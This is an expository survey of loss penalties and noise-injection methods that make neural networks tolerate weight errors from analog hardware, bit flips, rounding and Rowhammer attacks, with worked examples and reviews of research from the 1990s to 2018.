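# Loss terms that make neural networks robust to errors in their weights

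## How weight errors arise and how a loss term can guard against them

A neural network computes an answer from an input, such as an image, using a long list of stored numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and the finished network should use exactly those values, but analog chips store them imprecisely, memory cells flip bits, engineers round them to save space, and attackers can alter them. Any such change is a *weight perturbation*. Since the 1990s, researchers have added terms to the training objective to make networks tolerate weight perturbations. How useful such a term is depends on the kind of error and on how the term compares with ordinary training techniques, which were not designed for this purpose but may also help.

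### Weights, loss and penalty

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant to each result (a *bias*), and applies a simple function to the results. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A weight perturbation causes a mistake when it pushes a positive margin below zero.

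Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights, so it uses a *loss* rather than a count of mistakes. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is large for confident wrong answers and falls toward zero as the margin grows. The *training loss* is its average over the training examples. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, repeating this many thousands of times.

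A *penalty* is a term added to the loss, so that training minimizes loss(w) + λ·penalty(w), where the number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the loss. Penalties are one kind of *regularizer*, a technique that steers training toward certain kinds of solution. Most regularizers are generic and aim to improve accuracy on new data. For instance, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and dropout sets the outputs of random units to zero during training. A *tailored penalty* is designed specifically to make the network robust to weight perturbations. The measure of success is *perturbed accuracy*, the share of test examples that the network gets right with perturbed weights, alongside *clean accuracy*, the same share with intact weights.

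### Where the errors come from

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Input voltages drive currents through the devices, and the total current in each column gives one element of the matrix multiplication's result. This uses little energy, but the conductance never exactly matches the intended value. *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing* (2025) separates three effects in phase-change memory, one of the leading device types. Programming noise is the gap between the intended conductance and the one the hardware sets. Drift is the slow change in conductance afterwards, as the material relaxes. Read noise is the variation from one reading to the next. Drift and read noise still limit the precision of such devices, according to *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High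 Precision Reads* (2026).

Hardware can correct the predictable part of this error. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) tracked another kind of analog cell for 10, 30 and 60 days after programming and found that an adjusted read voltage could compensate for most of the average drift. The network still has to tolerate a random part, which varied from device to device and was larger in devices that had drifted further.

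Errors also occur in digital memory, sometimes because of a deliberate design choice. Running a chip's memory at a lower voltage saves energy, but below a certain voltage cells begin to fail, and the failure rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, estimated that a network able to tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would cut memory energy by roughly 30%. Common error-correcting codes are not enough at that rate, because they repair only one wrong bit per word and 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more. The damage also depends on which bit flips. In the fixed-point format that such chips use, flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by one step, while flipping the highest bit moves it by half of the representable range, which is more than a hundred steps with 8 bits.

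Rounding changes weights less than random bit errors do. *Quantization* stores each weight in a few bits by rounding it to the nearest point on a grid. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020) treats the rounding error as a perturbation of at most half the grid spacing. Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.6 decibels for 8-bit rounding and −0.65 decibels for random errors in 1% of the bits, which means the bit errors were larger overall than the weights themselves.

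Attackers can tamper with weights without physical access to the memory. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program activates one row of memory cells so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and bits flip there. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used this attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card to flip one bit of one 16-bit weight. Flipping the highest exponent bit cut the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08% in the most damaging of 50 attempts. Flipping a bit in the fractional part of the number left accuracy at 80.24%. Lin and colleagues recommended error-correcting memory, which slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), a later attack defeats that protection on the same card.

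An attacker may also want the network to appear to work normally. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy, from targeted ones, which make the network fail only on chosen inputs. Fei (2026), in *ROBBIN*, used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. The backdoor worked on close to 90% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%. Such an attack would be hard to detect from perturbed accuracy on ordinary test data.

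These errors differ in what determines them. A *random perturbation* comes from a probability distribution, as analog noise and low-voltage bit flips do. A *worst-case perturbation* is the most damaging change within a stated size limit, and a well-informed attacker can come close to it. Rounding errors, which are neither random nor malicious, stay within a known limit, so a network that tolerates the worst-case perturbation within that limit also tolerates rounding.

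Weight errors also differ in how their size depends on the weights. An *absolute perturbation* has a fixed size, while a *relative perturbation* grows in proportion to the weights. Noise in analog hardware fits neither description exactly. The noise model in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) depends on both the weight and the largest weight in its column. Measurements in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) show that phase-change devices with higher conductance have more noise, but less relative to the signal. For the network as a whole, though, the error is relative. A device has a limited range of conductances and engineers scale the weights to fill it, so doubling all the weights doubles the error when it is converted back into weight units.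 Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, therefore tie their noise to the largest weight in each filter, and point out that simply rescaling the weights cannot reduce the noise relative to them. The error is also relative in fixed-point memory whose range adapts to the largest weight.

### What a small error does to the loss

Most tailored penalties rest on one of two approximations, and both start from the same expansion. Let w be the weights, d a small perturbation, g the gradient, and H the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight moves. Then

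loss(w + d) ≈ loss(w) + Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ.

Suppose first that every dᵢ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s². The slope term averages to zero, because each error is as likely to help as to hurt. In the curvature term the products of two different errors also average to zero, and only the squares survive, each with average s². The expected loss is therefore about

loss(w) + (s²/2) · trace(H),

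where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Random noise thus costs little where the loss surface is flat and much where it curves sharply. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, derived the formula and checked it on fine-tuned networks, averaging over 100 draws of noise, and the approximation error was below 3%. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (2022) arrives at the same expression. A reader who meets it in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024), which traces the reasoning to Bishop's 1995 analysis of noisy inputs, will find it without the factor ½; the factor belongs there.

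Now let an adversary choose the errors, with no weight moving by more than e. The slope term no longer cancels. The adversary moves each weight by the full e in whichever direction raises the loss, so each weight contributes e times the absolute value of its slope, and the loss rises to about

loss(w) + e · Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

Alizadeh and colleagues prove that no other perturbation within the limit makes the slope term larger. For rounding, e is half the grid spacing.

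A network with two weights illustrates both formulas. The first layer multiplies its input by u = 2, and the second multiplies the result by v = 1. For an input of 1, the output is uv = 2, and ReLU has no effect because all the values are positive. If the desired output is 3 and the loss is half the squared difference, the loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5. The slopes of the loss are (uv − 3)v = −1 for u and (uv − 3)u = −2 for v. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are v² = 1 and u² = 4, so the trace is 5.

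Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 should then add (0.01/2) × 5 = 0.025 to the expected loss; the exact increase is 0.02505. A worst-case change of at most e = 0.1 per weight should add 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. The worst change lowers the weights to 1.9 and 0.9, which reduces the output to 1.71 and raises the loss by 0.332. This is about thirteen times the expected increase from random errors of comparable size. Halving s cuts the random increase to a quarter, while halving e only about halves the worst-case increase.

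The gap between 0.3 and 0.332 comes from curvature, which the worst-case formula leaves out. Curvature can account for the entire rise in loss. If the desired output were 2, the network would already be perfect, both slopes would be zero, and the formula would predict no damage, yet lowering both weights by 0.1 would still raise the loss by 0.042. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this omission. Finding the worst second-order term is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. In their test on a ResNet-18 with errors the size of 4-bit rounding, the slope term alone correlated strongly with the true rise in loss.

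Neither formula is useful for the exponent flip in the Rowhammer experiment, because both are expansions for small changes and that flip multiplies a typical 16-bit weight by 65,536.

### Why the scale of the weights matters

The same two weights show how easily a network can seem robust. If uv is the score of the correct class and the only other class always scores zero, then uv is also the margin. The table gives the margin for three choices of weights when the weights are intact, when each is lowered by 0.1 (an absolute error), and when each is lowered by 10% (a relative error).

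| u and v | Intact margin | After absolute error | After relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| 6 and 3 | 18 | 17.11 | 14.58 |
| 20 and 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 1.62 |

The weights in the second row are three times those in the first. The predictions are the same, since a positive score stays positive. The margin is nine times as large, but the absolute error reduces it by only about three times as much (0.89 instead of 0.29), so the reduction falls from 14.5% of the margin to 4.9%. The relative error reduces the margin by 19% in both rows.

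In any ReLU network without biases, scaling up all the weights increases tolerance to absolute weight errors but not to relative ones. Each route from input to output passes through one weight per layer, so with L layers every score is a sum of products of L weights. Multiplying all weights by a positive number c therefore multiplies every score, and the margin, by c to the power L without changing the ranking of the classes. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) starts from this property. If a fixed error e hits one weight, each product containing that weight changes by e times the other L − 1 weights, so the change grows only by c to the power L − 1. The effect of errors that hit several weights of the same product grows even more slowly. The share of the margin at risk therefore shrinks as 1/c. A relative error grows by a factor of c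 along with the weights, so the share of the margin at risk stays the same.

Lyu and Li prove that once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, further ordinary training on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights, though very slowly. Weight decay counteracts this growth. An experiment with absolute errors therefore has to control for the size of the weights, or a method that merely enlarges them will appear to confer robustness.

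In the third row of the table, the product is still 2, so the network computes the same function as in the first row, but an absolute error of 0.1 eliminates the margin. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) explains more generally that multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next by it leaves the output unchanged, but can greatly change measures computed from the weights. In the squared-loss example above, the trace is u² + v², which is 5 for the first row, about 400 for the third, and 4 when both weights equal the square root of 2. A penalty on the trace would push the layers toward balance. This would make the network more robust to absolute errors without enlarging its output, but would not help against relative errors.

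One remedy, used in *ASAM* (2021), is to measure sensitivity with perturbations that scale with the weights. The resulting measure does not change when the weights are rescaled in ways that leave the loss unchanged. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) notes that such a measure still depends on the overall scale of the classifier. The table shows why. With cross-entropy, the 10% cut raises the loss by about 0.054 in the first row and by less than a millionth in the second, although both networks lose 19% of their margin. A small rise in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a network tolerates relative errors, unless it is being compared with networks whose outputs have a similar scale.

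### Three ways to train for tolerance

The most direct method is to compute a penalty by formula and add it to the loss. Alizadeh and colleagues add a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) adds a bound on how much a limited change to every weight can reduce the margin. The formula makes clear what the penalty guards against, but the penalty is only as good as the approximation or bound behind it. A penalty on the gradient also takes a lot of computation, because training must differentiate the gradient itself.

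Another method is to inject errors during training. Each step disturbs the weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the undisturbed weights. *Random weight perturbation* (RWP) uses fresh random noise at each step. Stutz and colleagues use random bit flips and combine the resulting gradient with the gradient at the intact weights to protect clean accuracy. Because the method does not rely on an expansion, it can also train against large errors. For small Gaussian noise, it minimizes the loss plus the trace term on average, but a single draw can be far from that average. In the two-weight example with desired output 3, raising both weights by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.262, and lowering both by 0.1 raises it by 0.332. The curvature effect is the mean of these two changes, 0.035, and the slope term is much larger in either draw. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the gradients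 at w + d and w − d, which cancels the slope term but takes twice the computation of an ordinary step.

The remaining route searches for a damaging perturbation at each training step and trains the network against it. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), a generic regularizer, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss and computes the training gradient there. Stutz and colleagues take several such steps and after each one keep only as many flipped bits as the attacker's budget allows. Tsai and colleagues use a similar search as a test, called a *weight PGD attack*. It repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, then pulls back any weight that has moved past the limit. Unlike a valid upper bound, a search can understate the danger because it can miss the worst perturbation. Accuracy under a weight PGD attack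 is therefore an upper limit on accuracy in the worst case.

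## 1990s and 2000s: from weight noise in training to explicit fault-tolerance penalties

In the early 1990s, researchers who wanted to run neural networks on analog chips began adding noise to the weights during training. Murray and Edwards worked out how this noise affects the training error in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, and published a fuller analysis in 1994. Their derivation shows what a penalty must contain to replace the noise.

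### What weight noise adds to the error

Murray and Edwards trained multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) whose units used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function from 0 to 1. During training, they applied multiplicative, or relative, noise by replacing each weight wᵢ with wᵢ(1 + bᵢ), where the bᵢ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s².

Let o be the network's output, y the target and r = o − y the remaining error, so that the loss is ½r². To second order, the noisy output is

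o + Σᵢ bᵢwᵢ ∂o/∂wᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ bᵢbⱼwᵢwⱼ ∂²o/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ.

Now subtract y, square, halve, and average over the noise. As in the general expansion, only the terms in bᵢ² survive the averaging, and up to second order this leaves

½r² + (s²/2) Σᵢ wᵢ² (∂o/∂wᵢ)² + (s²/2) r Σᵢ wᵢ² ∂²o/∂wᵢ².

The result is the curvature formula of the previous section, applied to squared error and to noise that scales with each weight.

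The term with the squared derivative penalizes the output's sensitivity to each weight. It is never negative, and Murray and Edwards expected it to favour networks in which no single weight matters much. The term with r can have either sign and matters mostly early in training, when the error is still large. Murray and Edwards thought it could speed up learning by drawing the weights toward promising regions even where the raw error was higher. In a ReLU network that uses each weight only once, the output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so the term with r is zero almost everywhere and only the sensitivity penalty remains.

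Murray and Edwards tested these predictions on two small tasks: telling 16 × 16 pixel images of eyes from other parts of faces, and recognizing the 26 letters drawn on a 5 × 5 grid. The noise was uniform, with a maximum of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of each weight, and it shrank to 1% as training converged. (A maximum of 40% means a standard deviation of about 23%.) They trained 35 networks for each task and noise level, deleted up to a quarter of the weights at random, and measured accuracy on the training data. On both tasks, networks trained with noise lost accuracy more slowly as more weights were deleted.

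This is good evidence that noise in training can help, but weak evidence for the formula. Deleting a weight is a relative error of 100%, far too large for a second-order expansion to be reliable, and Murray and Edwards acknowledge that the expansion is not quantitatively valid even at 40%. They also compared training with noise only to training without it, so the experiment does not show whether weight decay would have done as well.

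Noise also raised the eye detector's accuracy on unseen faces, from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with 40% noise. Murray and Edwards attributed this to the sensitivity term, which is small when hidden units are firmly on or off, because a sigmoid is flat at both ends. Small changes in the input have little effect on such units. On the letter task, the networks trained with noise were also more robust to disturbed inputs. Noise levels up to about 30% shortened training, averaged over 1,000 random starting points per level.

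Weight noise does not improve generalization on every task. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, compared noise on the weights with noise on the inputs, using one regression problem and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalization on both, but weight noise did so only on the classification problem. Murray and Edwards's result is consistent with this, since their eye detector was a classifier. An's analysis suggests that weight noise did not help on both problems because it makes the output a smooth function of the weights, whereas generalization depends on how the output varies with the input. A network can therefore become more tolerant of weight errors without becoming more accurate on new data.

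### Writing the sensitivity into the loss

Once the effect of the noise is known, training can minimize it directly instead of sampling it. José Luis Bernier and his colleagues did this for multilayer perceptrons. To first order, independent relative errors change the output by Σᵢ bᵢwᵢ ∂o/∂wᵢ, and the variance of this change is

s² Σᵢ wᵢ² (∂o/∂wᵢ)².

The sum is the squared sensitivity of the output on one example, and its average over the training data is the *mean squared sensitivity*. Bernier, Ortega and colleagues (1999), in *An Accurate Measure for Multilayer Perceptron Tolerance to Weight Deviations*, related this quantity to the rise in mean squared error when the weights deviate. If the mean squared error is defined without a factor of ½, the expected rise is s² times the mean squared sensitivity. This omits the term with r, which is small once the network fits its data.

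*Obtaining Fault Tolerant Multilayer Perceptrons Using an Explicit Regularization* (Bernier, Ortega and colleagues, 2000) turned the measure into a tailored penalty. The loss becomes

mean squared error + λ · mean squared sensitivity,

and setting λ = s² matches the penalty to noise of a known variance. Bernier and colleagues added the corresponding term to the ordinary learning rule and found that it gave more fault-tolerant networks than the other algorithm they tested. Bernier, Lopera and colleagues (2001), in *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability*, used related measures to connect fault tolerance with the size of the weights and with generalization.

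In the two-weight network of the previous section, an input of 1 gives an output of uv, so the squared sensitivity is u²v² + v²u², or twice the squared output. Because the errors are relative, making one weight larger and the other proportionally smaller does not change the penalty. The network can lower it only by shrinking its output and fitting the data less well. A wider network can also lower the penalty by dividing the same output among many paths whose errors partly cancel.

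### The linear case and weight decay

Much of the theory from the 2000s concerns the *radial basis function* (RBF) network, whose output is a weighted sum of features, o = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ. Each node has a center, and its output φᵢ is large for inputs near that center and small for inputs far away. If the centers and widths are fixed, training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ, and the network's output is linear in them.

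Additive noise dᵢ with variance s² changes the error on one example from r to r + Σᵢ dᵢφᵢ. The expected squared error is therefore

r² + s² Σᵢ φᵢ².

The added term contains no weights, so it raises the error of every possible network by the same amount. The best weights therefore do not change, and no training method that minimizes this expected error can improve on ordinary least squares.

Multiplicative noise changes the error to r + Σᵢ bᵢwᵢφᵢ. After averaging over the noise and the training examples, the expected error is

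mean squared error + s² Σᵢ gᵢwᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the average of φᵢ² over the training data. Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, derives this form and credits it to Bernier and colleagues. It is weight decay with a separate strength for each weight. If all the features have the same average square g, it is exactly ordinary weight decay with strength s²g. Sum used the resemblance to explain why weight decay had already improved fault tolerance in several earlier studies.

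The two penalties can still choose very different weights. For a single example with features 10 and 1 and a target of 10, many pairs of weights fit perfectly. Very mild weight decay selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.99 and 0.10, so almost all of the output comes from the first feature. The feature-weighted penalty selects 0.5 and 5, so each feature contributes 5. With 10% relative noise in the weights, the expected squared error is 0.98 for the weight-decay solution and 0.50 for the feature-weighted one, even though the latter's weights have a much larger sum of squares. Rescaling the features to equal average squares before training would remove the difference between the penalties.

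In the additive case, the added term is constant because the loss is squared error. Li and Liu (2016) showed in *Whiteout* that, for generalized linear models such as logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy), noise adds roughly half the variance of the score times the curvature of the loss with respect to the score. They put the noise on the nodes, but the same approximation works for noise on the weights. The curvature is constant for squared error, but for logistic regression it is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability, and it falls toward zero as predictions become confident. Additive weight noise therefore rewards large scores in a linear classifier, which the model can obtain by enlarging its weights.

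The choice between additive and multiplicative noise also matters for rounding. Sum rounded 10,000 random numbers between −4 and 4 to an 8-bit format with steps of 1/32, found that the ratio of the error to the number had a variance of 0.0054, and treated rounding as multiplicative noise. But about 0.0039 of that variance comes from numbers smaller than 1/64 in size, which make up only 1 in 256 of the range and round to zero, an error of 100%. The rounding error is at most 1/64 whatever the number's size, so an additive model fits it better. Under that model, a linear network trained on squared error needs no penalty.

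### Dead nodes

Hardware can also lose a whole node, so that its output is stuck at zero. Earlier methods for this *open fault* averaged the error over the possible faulty networks, which works when at most one node fails. If any number of nodes can fail, a network with M nodes has 2ᴹ − 1 faulty versions. Leung and Sum (2008), in *A Fault-Tolerant Regularizer for RBF Networks*, avoided listing them. Assuming Gaussian noise in the output data, they derived an objective with a simple regularizer from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

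Sum's account of the same problem gives the formula. If each node fails independently with probability p, the best weights minimize

mean squared error + p [Σᵢ gᵢwᵢ² − mean of o²].

The first part of the bracket is the feature-weighted decay that multiplicative noise produces. When o² is written out as a double sum, subtracting the mean squared output cancels the squares and leaves only products of two different nodes' contributions, with a minus sign. The regularizer therefore does not penalize a weight by itself. It rewards nodes that push the output in the same direction, because they can substitute for one another, and penalizes nodes that cancel each other out.

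A two-node network shows the difference from weight decay. Suppose both nodes have the value 1, the target is 2, and each node fails with probability 0.1.

| Weights | Sum of squared weights | Regularizer | Expected squared error with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −3 | 34 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1.053 and 1.053 | 2.22 | −0.22 | 0.21 |

The first three networks fit the target exactly when intact. Of these, the network with weights 1 and 1 has the smallest weight-decay penalty and is also the most fault-tolerant, so weight decay provides most of the benefit. The best network overall has weights slightly above 1, to make up for the output that dead nodes will remove. Weight decay of any positive strength pulls both weights below 1, so tuning its strength cannot reach this optimum.

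Leung and Sum's experiments were consistent with this analysis. They found that their regularizer gave better fault tolerance than several conventional methods, including regularizers based on weight decay, and that it could improve the generalization of a network with no faults.

Sum also derived a formula for the case in which at most one node fails and presented it as further evidence that weight decay suits node faults, but the published solution omits a term. Setting the derivative of Sum's objective to zero gives the same bracketed expression as the multinode formula, including the subtracted mean squared output, with a/(1 − a) in place of p, where a is the probability that a given node fails. In the two-node example, the best weights are again larger than 1. The case for weight decay is therefore stronger for multiplicative noise than for dead nodes.

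Later work extended these regularizers. *Fault Tolerant Regularizers for Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Qiao, Leung and Sum, 2009) considers connections that fail open, meaning that their weights become zero. It approximates the network as linear in its weights, which again splits the objective into the training error and a simple regularizer that ordinary backpropagation can handle. *l0-norm Based Centers Selection for Training Fault Tolerant RBF Networks* (2018) uses the average error under multiplicative noise and open faults together, and selects the RBF centers during the same training.

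### What noise injection minimizes

The formulas above give the expected error of a noisy network. Whether training with injected noise minimizes this error depends on how the gradient is computed.

For a single weight of 2 with a feature of 1, a target of 3 and squared error, the slope of the loss without noise is 2(2 − 3) = −2. If noise raises or lowers the weight by 10% with equal probability, the weight becomes 2.2 or 1.8, and the slope becomes −1.6 or −2.4. A method that applies these slopes directly to the clean weight follows their average, −2, which is the ordinary gradient, so the noise has no lasting effect.

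To minimize the noisy network's expected error, training has to differentiate with respect to the clean weight w, which enters the loss as w(1 + b). The chain rule then multiplies each slope by 1 + b. The slopes become −1.6 × 1.1 = −1.76 and −2.4 × 0.9 = −2.16, and their average is −1.96 instead of −2. The difference of 0.04 is the slope of the decay term s²w², which is 2 × 0.01 × 2. For any linear model, the gradient at the noisy weights averages to the ordinary gradient, and the factor 1 + bᵢ contributes the feature-weighted decay. In modern software, the gradient includes this factor if the program multiplies the weights by the noise inside the function that it differentiates, but not if it overwrites the weights first and differentiates with respect to the noisy values.

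Ho, Leung and Sum pointed this out for RBF networks in *On Weight-Noise-Injection Training* (2008), and extended the analysis to six training algorithms in *Convergence and Objective Functions of Some Fault/Noise-Injection-Based Online Learning Algorithms* (2010). They proved that all six converge with probability one, and derived the function that each minimizes. For additive or multiplicative weight noise, that function is the plain mean squared error, so they concluded that injecting weight noise cannot improve the fault tolerance of an RBF network.

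The linear calculation supports their conclusion, but for a different reason in each case. With additive noise, the injection minimizes the noisy network's expected error, but this gains nothing over ordinary training because that error differs from the ordinary one by a constant. With multiplicative noise, minimizing the expected error would help, but the injection doesn't do so because the update leaves out the factor 1 + bᵢ. The negative result for multiplicative noise therefore applies to that update rule and not to every form of noisy training.

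Multiplying a node's output φᵢ by 1 + bᵢ changes the RBF network's output exactly as multiplying the node's weight wᵢ by the same factor would. But the ordinary gradient for wᵢ contains the node's output, so with node noise the factor enters the update automatically. Ho and colleagues found that injecting multiplicative node noise or node faults does add a regularization term. *Regularization Effect of Random Node Fault/Noise on Gradient Descent Learning Algorithm* (2023) confirms that, for RBF networks, such training minimizes the expected error of a network with the same node disturbance, and relates the effect to dropout.

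For multilayer perceptrons, by contrast, *Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) proves that training with additive weight noise minimizes the expected error of the noisy network, which consists of the mean squared error and a smoothing term. No extra factor arises because the size of additive noise does not depend on the weights. The paper also proves that, with multiplicative noise, the training objective differs from the expected error of the noisy network.

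How much of the penalty's gradient multiplicative injection misses depends on the network. To second order, the gradient of the noisy network's expected loss contains a term s²wᵢHᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of weight i. This term acts like weight decay. Injection omits it by computing the gradient at the noisy weights and applying it to the clean ones, but keeps the pull toward regions with lower curvature. In the two-weight network, injection supplies half of the penalty's gradient, and in a chain of L weights multiplied together it supplies (L − 1)/L. It therefore supplies none of the gradient for a single layer, which agrees with the negative result for RBF networks, and most of it for a deep chain. Murray and Edwards's success with multilayer perceptrons is thus compatible with the RBF result.

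The missing term is a practical problem when the noise is in the hardware. A training program on a chip with imprecise weights may be able to measure the error of the noisy network without knowing the individual factors 1 + bᵢ. *A Limitation of Gradient Descent Learning* (2020) analyses training under such persistent noise and also finds that gradient descent attains the desired network if the noise is additive, but probably does not if it is multiplicative. Simulations on a simple regression problem and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, support this.

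For RBF networks, the update can be corrected if the variance of the noise is known. *Online training and its convergence for faulty networks with multiplicative weight noise* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2015) presents an online algorithm that minimizes the faulty network's training error. It proves that the algorithm converges when the learning rate stays below a limit set by the noise variance and the size of the node outputs, and that the weights approach the optimum as the learning rate goes to zero.

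## 2017 and 2018: measuring how fragile deep networks are

The fault-tolerance research of the 1990s and 2000s dealt mostly with small networks. By 2017, image classifiers had tens of millions of weights, and it was unclear how much damage they could take. Later papers often cite work from this period by Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman and by Arechiga and Michaels as early research on training for robustness. But both groups trained their networks in the usual way, without a robustness penalty, then damaged the weights and measured the remaining accuracy.

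### Damaging AlexNet one layer at a time

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked mainly with AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, while each unit in a dense layer has a separate weight for every input. The researchers used a public copy trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five with the highest scores. The intact network's top-5 accuracy was 0.791, compared with 0.005 for guessing.

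Each trial damaged a single layer, with three to five random draws per setting. The simplest damage was to set a random share of the layer's weights to zero. The table gives the results and the number of inputs per unit, calculated from the layer sizes that Cheney and colleagues list.

| Damaged layer | Inputs per unit | Top-5 accuracy with half the weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 363 | 0.269 |
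| Second convolutional | 1,200 | 0.607 |
| Third to fifth convolutional | 1,728 to 2,304 | at least 0.708 |

Zeroing weights in the first layer reduced accuracy roughly linearly with the share of weights zeroed. In the later convolutional layers, accuracy changed little until most of the weights were zeroed, then dropped steeply. Cheney and colleagues attributed the difference to redundancy. A unit in a later layer combines many features from the layer below, and some can substitute for others, whereas the first layer receives only raw pixels.

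Removing whole units, the deep-network counterpart of the dead nodes in the RBF studies, did more harm than zeroing the same number of scattered weights. This held for every layer and every intermediate share removed, except when 90% of the second layer was removed. The network lost more than 95% of its accuracy when half of the first layer's 96 filters were removed. A possible reason is that a filter still detects a degraded version of its feature after losing half its weights.

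The remaining experiment added Gaussian noise to every weight in a layer. The noise's standard deviation was a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Larger weights therefore received larger noise, so enlarging the weights could not make a layer seem more robust. At a multiple of one, noise in any layer above the second reduced accuracy by less than 6%. Noise of this size has about as much power as the weights themselves, because the weights average close to zero. The random bit errors that Stutz and colleagues measured at a 1% error rate are similarly large relative to the weights, but they affect all the layers at once.

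Cheney and colleagues repeated the noise test on VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, and found a similar pattern. Noise in any layer after the first layer of the third block reduced accuracy by less than 5.03% at a multiple of one and less than 23.9% at a multiple of two. Early layers were generally fragile, but noise in the second layer reduced accuracy by only 3.56% and 15.3% at the same two levels, so closeness to the input does not by itself make a layer fragile.

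### Does dropout explain the robust layers?

AlexNet's first two dense layers were its most robust. Zeroing up to 80% of the weights in either lowered accuracy by less than 4.8%. Cheney and colleagues called this unsurprising, because training had used dropout in these layers to discourage reliance on any single feature. If they were right, dropout, a general-purpose regularizer, had already provided much of the robustness that a penalty designed for weight errors is supposed to add.

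The idea is plausible, since dropout resembles the node-fault injection that adds a fault-tolerance term in RBF networks. But the experiment did not include an AlexNet trained without dropout as a control. The dense layers also differ from the others in size. They contain 37.7 million and 16.8 million weights, compared with 34,848 in the first convolutional layer, and their units have 9,216 and 4,096 inputs respectively.

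A layer could be robust to random zeroing of its weights simply because it is large. Suppose a unit adds up n equal contributions and each weight has an even chance of becoming zero. On average the sum halves, but halving all of a layer's outputs does not change the ranking of the classes in a ReLU network without biases. Random variation around that average can change the ranking. Its standard deviation is 1/√n of the average sum, which is 5.2% for 363 inputs and 1.0% for 9,216. In a real network the contributions partly cancel, which makes the relative variation larger, but a wide layer still has the advantage.

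The convolutional results also fit this account, since the layers with more inputs per unit were more robust. They do not prove it, because the number of inputs rises with distance from the image in the first three layers. Dropout may well have helped the dense layers, but these measurements cannot show how much.

### Single flipped bits

Radiation in space can cause a different kind of damage by flipping a bit in memory, which engineers call a *single event upset*. In *Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Harsh Computing Environments* (2018), a master's thesis supervised by Michaels, Arechiga injected such errors into the trained parameters of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small convolutional networks and three large image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3). The aim was to find out whether some architectures withstand flipped bits better than others.

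The MLPs were more robust than the small convolutional networks. Adding layers made both kinds of network more accurate, but made only the MLPs more robust. Larger filters made the convolutional networks more robust. Among the large classifiers, ResNet50 and InceptionV3 were more robust than VGG16.

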